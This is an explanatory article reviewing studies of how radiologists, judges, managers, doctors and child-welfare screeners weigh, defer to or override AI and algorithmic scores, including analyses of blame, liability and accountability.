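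With Agarwal and colleagues' estimated weights, the radiologist in this example would end up at only about 83%, because giving the AI too little weight offsets most of the double counting. The two errors together do more damage when the AI's prediction is uncertain. Suppose only 10% of patients have the condition, the radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance, and the AI's estimate is 30%. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything the radiologist saw and more, the right answer is 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so on its own it looks like evidence for the condition. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will go up to 79%, and one with the estimated weights will go up to about 59%, when both should have gone down from 50%.

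When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates after seeing it, although under Bayes' rule they should have lowered them. The researchers calculate that treating the AI as independent would shift the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, but models without this error fitted the data much worse and could not reproduce the harm. The Danish family doctors made a similar mistake with the redundant dipstick.

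The radiologists probably didn't underweight the AI because they thought it was poor. They had seen figures on its performance and 50 examples of its output, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They may have believed that the tool was good without knowing how much a prediction of 30% should change the judgment of somebody who had already looked at the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken understanding of the AI.

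Radiologists who judged their own accuracy well may have gained somewhat more from the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment and measured how closely each radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy when working alone. Unlike He and colleagues, Martin calculated this from unaided readings of other patients, so radiologists could not appear overconfident just because they ignored the AI's advice. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely by one standard deviation gained about half a percentage point more accuracy from the AI.

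That difference is small, though the average gain on Martin's measure was also only about half a point. The result is no longer significant at the usual level if each radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054), or if another common measure of the match between confidence and accuracy is used (p = 0.24). It also doesn't show that overconfidence is the problem, because too much and too little confidence count the same on Martin's main measure.

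Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This conclusion is based on how the radiologists used the AI in the experiment, and they might learn to use it better with training or more experience.

### Believed ability and actual ability

Deferring to a better source is often the right decision. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them. If the reviewer always overrides the AI, correct decisions fall from 90 to 80. The reviewer improves on the AI only by picking out enough of the other eight cases, and a general belief that the AI is better or worse doesn't help identify them.

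Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of too much trust. Its automated navigation system failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits. Trust should also rise and fall with the machine's ability, because an operator who trusts a good system and a bad one almost equally will be wrong about at least one of them.

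AI systems have improved quickly, so a professional's opinion of them may be out of date even if it was once accurate. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray, without the patient's history. Distrust learned from that model would be a poor guide to a current system. But opinions can change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year.

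The radiologists may have learned that the AI was better than they had thought. But each was also reading almost twice as many scans a month, so some may have checked the AI's findings less carefully.

Experience can also make people too trusting when the cases change. Lee and See argue that trust should be specific to a machine's particular functions and the situation. After two years of good results with a tool that finds blood clots, a radiologist still has little evidence of how well it will read images from a new scanner, or whether another product from the same company can recognise a fracture.

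## Do people follow a source more when it can share the responsibility?

A reviewer may keep a score to share responsibility for a decision that could turn out badly, regardless of the score's accuracy. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to a low, medium or high level on a task in which some judgements mattered more than others, then offered them advice. Everyone took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, which suggests that they wanted to improve their answers. But experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. *Taking advice* attributes this to a wish to share responsibility when a mistake would be costly.

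A simpler explanation is that people want a better answer. They usually give advice too little weight, so someone taking extra care over an important judgement may take more advice because it improves the answer. An experimenter can separate this motive from the wish to share blame by offering bad advice, which is useful only for sharing blame.

The idea that people follow a source more when it can share the responsibility leads to opposite predictions about algorithms. One is that people will follow an algorithm less than a human, because nobody can fire it or make it explain itself to a committee. The other is that they will follow it more, because it can't defend itself and is therefore convenient to blame. Bocian and Dong (2024) give the second prediction some support in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, where they found that people hold an AI morally responsible for their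 own transgressions but not for other people's.

Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested whether people hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm. The 288 participants, young professionals and graduate students in Germany, were given either promotions or dismissals to decide and could delegate the decision to an algorithm. Some could test the algorithm first. Participants tended to delegate dismissals more readily than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had tested the algorithm and how much they trusted it. Overall, their reluctance to use an algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame. Participants could delegate only to an algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have preferred to pass the dismissals to a person.

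### Managers and a bad sales forecast

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2024), in *Managerial advice-taking*, gave managers a bad forecast and a way to avoid responsibility for it. The 143 managers, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, each managed a budget and at least one employee. They imagined running a business that makes walking aids and decided how many to produce in the coming year. An adviser recommended a number, which they could change. Some managers read that the adviser was a human marketing expert, and others read that it was an AI.

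The recommendation was deliberately poor. Sales trended upward by 5% a year, but the forecasting method only blended last year's sales (70%) with last year's forecast (30%), so it tended to lag behind. Managers saw five years of sales next to the adviser's earlier forecasts and could tell how far off the forecasts had been.

The company's board would accept an error of up to 10%. If the error was larger, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written explanation of at least 200 characters. Some managers wouldn't have to explain an error, however large, if they left the recommended forecast unchanged.

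| Adviser | Exemption for an unchanged forecast | Managers | Average change to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

The average change ignores direction, so moving a forecast of 200,000 to either 210,000 or 190,000 counts as a 5% change. The exemption cut the average change by almost half when the adviser was human, but slightly increased it when the adviser was an AI. Without the exemption, managers treated the two advisers almost identically, so they don't seem to have disliked AI in general. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers were willing to share responsibility with the human but less willing to do so with the AI.

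The evidence for this difference is weaker than it appears in the table. The interaction between the exemption and the type of adviser falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). It also relies on statistical adjustment, which raises the difference between the two effects from 3.1 percentage points in the raw averages to 4.1 in the regression. The regression adjusts for satisfaction with the advice, among other things, but managers rated their satisfaction after making their forecast, so the exemption may have affected those ratings.

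One unusual person can also shift the average in groups this small. The largest change anyone made to the forecast was 30.8%. In a group of 33, replacing a manager who changes the forecast by 5% with one who changes it by 30.8% raises the average by about 0.8 percentage points, which is as large as the whole increase in the AI groups.

In the paper's regression, the finding that the exemption made managers change their forecasts less (p = 0.008) applies only to those with a human adviser, though the paper reports it as a general effect. Across both advisers, the average change was 5.1% without the exemption and 4.7% with it. It is also unclear whether the exemption made forecasts worse. The error with a human adviser rose by 1.4 points, but the p-value of 0.09 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.18.

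The study's exclusions are also a problem. Aschauer and colleagues excluded 82 of the 225 managers for getting a comprehension question wrong, which left 87 without the exemption and 56 with it. If the groups started at equal size, chance would rarely produce such an imbalance, so the exclusions probably removed more of the managers with the exemption, who had an extra rule to understand. Those who remained may have been more careful readers than the managers they were compared with, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. The main finding depends on the smallest remaining group, the 23 managers with a human adviser and an exemption.

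Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that managers held the human more responsible for the forecast than the AI. The exemption changed the managers' own accountability in the same way with either adviser. Managers with the exemption felt less responsible for the final forecast whether the adviser was human (p = 0.001) or an AI (p = 0.010), and they considered the two about equally competent. So sharing the decision with an AI seems to have relieved managers of responsibility too, but they relied more on the bad forecast only when it came from a human.

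Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to blame a human adviser more readily than they would blame an AI. But they didn't ask managers about this, and the imaginary board excused an unchanged forecast whether it came from a human or an AI.

Some managers may have just wanted to avoid typing an explanation. They earned little for accuracy, since the payment rule implies that cutting the error by one percentage point was worth about three cents. Aschauer and colleagues reply that laziness would have had the same effect with both advisers. This is a good answer if the advisers' effects really differed, but that difference is the least certain part of the result.

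They also conclude that managers are more willing to share responsibility with an AI they see as socially competent (p = 0.071). However, the questions used to measure perceived social competence came from a scale about unease with robots, and one asked whether people would feel very nervous "just standing in front of a robot". Managers who are comfortable around machines might change an AI's forecast less for reasons unrelated to blame.

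### Choosing an adviser

Perceived responsibility may influence which adviser people choose. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, 2023), 806 people chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser for a medical or financial decision and rated how responsible each adviser was. Some read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser.

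Participants considered the human more responsible than the algorithm, and their ratings of responsibility predicted whether they preferred the human, even after the researchers accounted for how competent each adviser seemed. The disclaimer affected how responsible the human seemed, but not the algorithm. Perhaps participants had never expected the algorithm to take any responsibility, even without a disclaimer.

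This is more direct evidence about perceived responsibility than the forecasting experiment. But part of it has the same weakness as the explanation of the Greek teachers' marks, because the researchers randomly assigned the disclaimer but not the ratings. A stronger test would be whether the disclaimer made people choose the human less often, and the article's abstract doesn't report such an effect. Choosing an adviser is also different from following one, since a patient may want to hear from a human doctor and still reject the advice.

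The journal published a correction, *Erratum to “Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors”* (2025), so the article's exact figures are worth checking against it before use.

### Who gets the blame when a person works with an AI?

People hold AI systems partly responsible for bad outcomes. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on research led by the philosopher Louis Longin, in which people divided responsibility between a human user and an AI assistant, but not between a user and an instrument without AI.

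But people seem to assign less responsibility to an AI than to a human in the same position. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't show which partner had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two partners. They assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI.

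In the fourth experiment, some participants judged an employee they had read about, and others imagined that they were the employee:

| The employee's partner | Responsibility given to another employee | Responsibility given to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 55 | 45 |
| An AI | 64 | 56 |

Participants who imagined being the employee assigned themselves about 10 points less responsibility than they assigned another person when the partner was a colleague, and about 8 points less when the partner was an AI. They therefore shifted almost as much blame to the AI as to the colleague, though the AI had a smaller share to begin with. This shift is compatible with Bocian and Dong's finding that people are more willing to blame an AI for their own misconduct than for someone else's.

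The slider made participants divide all the responsibility between two partners. They couldn't put any on the bank that introduced the AI or the company that built it, though people might in a real dispute. They also only imagined the situation, so they risked nothing by accepting blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the human gets more of the blame because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In a mediation analysis of their second experiment, this belief accounted for about 44% of the effect. But as in the Greek experiment, participants gave their ratings of this belief only after the answers about blame that the ratings are meant to explain.

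*When Humans Collaborate with AI* (2023) covers arrangements closer to the review of a score, in which an algorithm makes a first assessment and a human uses it to reach a judgement. In four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading, people blamed the human more.

People can blame an adviser more without punishing the person who followed the advice any less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed selfish advice. They rated responsibility on a scale where higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser and less for the decision-maker. The average was 37.8 when the adviser was human and 35.7 when it was an AI. This difference is statistically significant but very small compared with the standard deviation of about 26. The observers didn't punish people less for following a human than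 for following an AI. If superiors behave similarly, a reviewer who chooses a human's advice for protection may gain very little.

### Feeling responsible without a real choice

The design of a review system can also change how responsible a reviewer feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 lay people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to pick an action. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action.

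In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they, the system and its developer were responsible for it. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those who could choose between several, even though no choice would have saved the drone. Whether participants had two, four or six actions made no detectable difference.

It is less clear whether the responsibility moved to the AI. According to the abstract, participants' judgements about the AI and the developer did not change between conditions. The results section confirms this for the developer but reports a significant difference for the AI (Kruskal-Wallis test, H = 11.35, p < 0.01). This test checks whether ratings tend to be higher in some groups than in others. A follow-up comparison found a difference between people with one available action and people with six, but the paper reports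 only that ratings "varied more" with one action, not whether they were higher or lower. Until someone checks the direction in the data Faas and colleagues published, the experiment is poor evidence for or against a shift of responsibility to the AI.

Faas and colleagues also infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because the participants agreed to some extent that "the system was responsible for the crash". But people say a faulty brake was responsible for an accident when they mean only that the brake caused it.

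The experiment provides little evidence on whether feeling less responsible makes people more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Participants with one available action rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, while the other groups rejected all their available actions 6 to 11 times. If anything, the people who felt least responsible rejected the AI's recommendation slightly more often. Participants had little reason to reject every action, because in the first nine flights the AI always left the correct one available and rejecting them all could not resolve the problem.

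### For whom does responsibility matter?

Some evidence suggests that managers are less willing to follow a source that can't share the responsibility, at least when the decision is ethically doubtful. *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. Managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. In morally neutral situations, the source made no difference.

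A second set of experiments, by Gaczek and Leszczyński, connects this feeling to decisions. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, managers who worked with an AI on marketing decisions felt more responsible than those who worked with a human team and were less willing to do something ethically questionable. The university says they were less willing because they felt more responsible. This is plausible, since *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions* (2022) found that marketing managers who feel highly responsible for a decision are less likely to accept recommendations in general. But working with an AI could also have separately made managers feel more responsible and act more cautiously.

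These results may not carry over to a teacher or doctor who reviews a score. Using private information about a job candidate is an obvious ethical problem, whereas keeping a mark that is slightly too low may feel like a routine decision. If so, the source might not affect how responsible the reviewer feels, just as it didn't for the managers in neutral situations.

Among doctors, responsibility sharing doesn't explain the largest effect of an AI label. Danish family doctors changed their estimates much more after a dipstick result than after an equally accurate AI result. A dipstick can't take any blame, and participants in Longin's research gave none to an instrument without AI. If the doctors had wanted to share responsibility, they should have relied on the AI at least as much as on the dipstick. They might have felt that following a standard test was easier to defend, but that protection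 would come from accepted medical practice, not from the test.

The Greek teachers' behaviour is also hard to explain this way. According to Megalokonomou, they considered the AI less accountable than a colleague, yet they corrected its harsh marks less fully. If people prefer a source that can answer for its mistakes, the teachers should have corrected the AI's marks more fully. Because the survey was anonymous, they also had no blame to avoid, so the convenience of blaming a machine doesn't readily explain the result either.

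## What does a professional risk by overriding a score?

Most professionals can get into trouble for a bad decision, unlike the Greek teachers in their anonymous survey. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a score may face harder questions than one who wrongly keeps it. It can then be rational for a reviewer to keep a score they think is probably wrong.

### When blame outweighs accuracy

Suppose a score is either right or wrong, and overriding a wrong score corrects it. Any mistake costs the reviewer 1 unit of blame, and a mistaken override costs an extra amount, Δ. If p is the probability the reviewer gives to the score being wrong, the expected costs are:

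cost of keeping the score = p

cost of overriding it = (1 − p) × (1 + Δ)

A reviewer who is 60% sure that the score is wrong may still keep it if mistaken overrides attract twice as much blame as other mistakes (Δ = 1). If other mistakes attract one unit of blame, the reviewer can expect 0.6 units for keeping the score and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units for overriding it. If the reviewer's 60% is accurate, keeping the score in 100 such cases leaves 60 errors, when overriding would have left 40.

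This reviewer's tipping point is Δ = 0.5. In general, the reviewer overrides only when the odds that the score is wrong exceed the ratio of the penalty for a mistaken override to the penalty for a mistaken acceptance. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, the reviewer has to be more than 80% sure that the score is wrong, and if it brings nine times as much, more than 90% sure.

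Reviewers would behave the same way whether their superiors blamed them more for mistaken overrides or less for mistakes that followed the score. Cutting the blame for following a mistaken score by a third has the same effect as raising the blame for a mistaken override by 50%. You therefore can't tell from reviewers' decisions alone whether they fear punishment for overriding or are protected when they comply.

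McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a more general version in which the two kinds of mistake can have different costs. One of their examples is a judge who can jail or release a defendant before trial. If the algorithm recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant only when the probability of a new crime or a missed court date is no higher than:

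release threshold = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Here c₁ is the cost of jailing someone harmless, c₂ is the cost of releasing someone who offends or disappears, and Δ is the extra cost to the judge if that person was released against the recommendation. The judge's probability already reflects the recommendation, so Δ covers only the pressure to comply, not what the judge learns from the algorithm.

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2, a judge who fears no extra blame releases anyone whose risk is at most 1/3. If the extra blame, Δ, is 2, the threshold falls to 1/5. The judge will then jail a defendant with a 25% risk, even though release is the better decision based on c₁ and c₂ alone.

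McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger Δ makes people follow recommendations at least as often and never improves their decisions. In some settings it makes a recommendation worse than none, because the judge stops acting on information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. Extra blame doesn't affect a judge who is certain of the right answer, so the damage comes from uncertain cases. They therefore suggest sometimes withholding the recommendation in those cases, which helps if the judge can then decide without extra blame.

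Overriding a score is often riskier in one direction than the other. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge may therefore feel free to overrule a recommendation to release but not a recommendation to jail.

Δ may also be greater than zero when nobody else will check the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. A reviewer who overrides a correct score is worse off than if they had done nothing, and may find that especially painful. This could help explain why the Greek teachers left so much of the error uncorrected. It would explain the difference between the labels only if the teachers minded wrongly overriding an AI more than wrongly overriding a colleague.

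### Bail judges in Kentucky

A recommendation usually gives a reviewer new information and also changes the consequences of a mistake, so it is hard to tell which one changed the decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which reviewers had most of the information before the recommendations were introduced.

When police in Kentucky arrested someone, a court officer phoned a judge to discuss bail. The officer could tell the judge whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law kept the same checklist but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

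The recommendation seems to have affected judges' decisions through more than the information it gave them, since they could already learn the risk level. Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, for whom it made no recommendation, as the comparison group. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of decisions that did not require money rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the estimated rise was 6.2 points, or about 40% of the rate for those just above it.

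The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges got new information. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases where they had not, the recommendation still increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. It also had an effect of about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors, even though judges could easily see that these people were low-risk without the checklist.

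Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. That fits the results, but Albright didn't measure whether judges feared blame. They may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute and they thought they should defer to the legislature. Or they may have inferred from it that "moderate" defendants were safer than they had assumed, since the checklist's levels ranked defendants but gave no probabilities. That last explanation works less well for defendants with no risk factors. A study could test the blame explanation by checking whether the recommendation had a larger effect on judges about to face an election.

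Protection from blame makes professionals more willing to do whatever the recommendation supports. This doesn't always make them more cautious, since the Kentucky judges became more lenient.

Aschauer and colleagues changed Δ more directly by excusing managers who left a forecast unchanged, but their evidence was weak.

### What jurors hold against doctors

Doctors fear that a patient will sue them. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI's recommendation. But one doctor also expected to be blamed for trusting the AI if a patient then died by suicide.

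Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would judge such cases. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

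In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German adults | German doctors |
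|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article gives the third figure for German doctors as 60.07, an obvious misprint. Its other results imply about 6.07.)

In the first experiment, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard or high. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants thought it more reasonable to give the high dose when the AI advised it than to reject that advice and give the standard dose. Following the old professional advice to stick to standard care therefore protected doctors less than one might expect.

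The newer American sample shows the same pattern, but the AI's agreement raised the rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues treat the ratings for accepting and rejecting a high-dose recommendation as equivalent. Americans may have become less impressed by AI since 2020, when Tobia and colleagues ran their survey, but the two studies also worded the question differently. All the groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave the high dose.

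These ratings can't be turned directly into a value for Δ, because participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and they heard no expert witnesses. The ratings also cover only cases in which a patient was harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still be safer overriding it, since a patient who recovers has no reason to sue.

Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI finds something they don't. In research by Bernstein and colleagues, described in Medicine@Brown (2025), mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, and more did when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient to a third. An AI that makes the same mistake may therefore give a radiologist some protection,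 but disagreeing with a correct AI leaves a record that a lawyer can use.

The risk also depends on how the radiologist reached the decision. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on another mock-jury study, in which a radiologist wrongly overruled an AI that had flagged a brain bleed, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alert, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

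### The risk of seeming to depend on AI

Colleagues' opinions, though, can discourage a professional from relying on an algorithm. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, a 2025 experiment, 276 practising clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a doctor and rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a doctor who didn't use generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for making decisions. The clinicians still thought AI could improve accuracy to some extent.

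Members of the public also think less of doctors who use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 when the description didn't mention AI and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. They were less willing to make an appointment with the doctor who used AI.

To include this pressure in the model, suppose that keeping an AI's score costs the reviewer r units of reputation whether or not the score is right:

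cost of keeping the score = p + r

For the reviewer who is 60% sure that the score is wrong and faces double blame for a mistaken override, the expected penalty is still 0.8 for overriding but is now 0.6 + r for keeping the score. If r is more than 0.2, the second pressure outweighs the first and the reviewer overrides, which is the better decision. But a reviewer who faces no extra blame for overriding and is only 45% sure that the score is wrong would also override if r is more than 0.1, rejecting scores that are more likely right than wrong just to seem independent.

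It is unclear how large r is when a hospital shows everyone the AI's output. The clinicians judged doctors for using AI, not for agreeing with it in a particular case, and a doctor who consults the AI and then overrules it has still used it. The penalty may therefore discourage doctors from consulting an AI more than it encourages them to override one. It may also fade as more doctors use these tools, but patients can sue over a bad override as long as courts treat the AI's advice as relevant.

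### When accountability makes people check

People follow bad automated advice even when they have no blame to fear. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a flight simulation in which an automated aid gave students six wrong instructions. The students followed an average of 3.92, even though the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Fear of blame therefore can't fully explain deference, and making people more accountable might help if it gives them a reason to check the instruments.

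Some experiments support this. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins cites the study in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability can improve performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a combat simulation. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but only when they were not held accountable.

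Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they performed in a flight simulator. Perhaps the pilots' training had already made them feel as accountable as an experimenter could. A reminder may also be too weak. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that telling people they were responsible for a final hiring decision didn't make them any better at handling an AI's advice. Pilots who already felt accountable for their use of the automation did check it more often, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

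It also matters what people have to answer for. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished accountability for the outcome of a decision from accountability for the process behind it. They concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided to an audience whose views they don't know. People tend to give an audience what it wants if they know what that is, and to look for ways to defend a decision if they have already committed themselves.

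A reviewer who is judged only on outcomes may see following the recommended score as the safest choice, because it provides an excuse if things go badly. So may a reviewer who knows that their manager dislikes overrides, as some of the Polish job-centre clerks apparently did. Agreeing with a score because agreement is easy to defend is defensive conformity. If reviewers have to explain what evidence they checked, agreeing without checking is harder to defend, and a well-reasoned override that turns out badly may be forgiven. The mock jurors' response to the radiologist who read the scan twice fits this idea.

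Accountability can also make an algorithm more attractive. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people recruited online to estimate the value of a house. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others were stating its value on a business loan application that a bank would review. They then saw an estimate from either an estate agent or an algorithm and could revise their own.

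When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave its advice a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when applying for a loan. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people facing scrutiny, such as the loan applicants, like algorithms because they seem objective. Telling participants that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate raised the weight of the algorithm's advice to 0.65 for the sale but made no clear difference for the loan (0.70). For the human adviser, it raised the weight in the loan group from 0.58 to 0.79. The researchers suggest accountable people pay more attention to the 10% of estimates an algorithm gets wrong, but the evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, because the three-way interaction has a p-value of 0.02 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.05 in a two-tailed one.

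The experiment doesn't show whether accountability improved anyone's judgement, because the advice was always 6% below the participant's first estimate, whatever the house was worth. The two tasks also differed in more than accountability. A lower figure may have seemed safer on a loan application because a bank is unlikely to object to it.

Sharing responsibility with an AI could weaken a professional's motive to check its advice. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 96 doctors in China to four groups of 24. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change the diagnosis. One group read that doctors bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. In a third group, called "dynamic", the system reminded doctors of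 their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received no instructions about responsibility.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, which suggests that simply telling doctors the decision is theirs has little effect. Doctors who shared responsibility equally did worse than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The reminder group did better (p = 0.004).

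The equal-responsibility and reminder groups both agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, and changed their diagnoses more often. If the difference in their accuracy is real, the reminder must have helped doctors choose which advice to accept, rather than making them resist advice in general. Liu and Wu suggest that equal responsibility led to diffusion of responsibility, in which people make less effort because they feel someone else shares the duty. But they didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt.

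The confidence results are also hard to interpret. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between a doctor's confidence, from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 for a correct diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one. For this gap to average 0.040 across cases, doctors who were wrong in 28% of cases would have needed almost no confidence in their wrong diagnoses and almost complete confidence in the correct ones. The 0.040 may instead be the difference between each doctor's average confidence and average accuracy, which would be a much weaker test of whether they knew which diagnoses were wrong.

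## Do overrides in real work improve decisions?

Two detailed studies of real decisions had opposite results. Staff on an American child welfare hotline caught many scores that a computer fault had made too low. But most bail judges in a large American city did worse than the algorithm they overruled.

### A faulty score on a child welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. A high score means the county is likely to remove a child from the home later or to receive another report about the family. If the removal risk alone scores 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener can still reject it with a supervisor's approval.

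The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, mainly because its database queries returned zeros where the records held other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the scores the tool should have shown and treated the fault as a natural experiment, a useful comparison that no researcher arranged. Deliberately giving screeners false scores about real children would have been unethical.

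Suppose two calls both scored 13, but one should have scored 18. A screener who relies only on the score would be equally likely to investigate either. But the screeners also knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct information.

| Calls | Share that screeners investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 shown, and the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
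| Other calls with a score of 11–15 shown | About 30% |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

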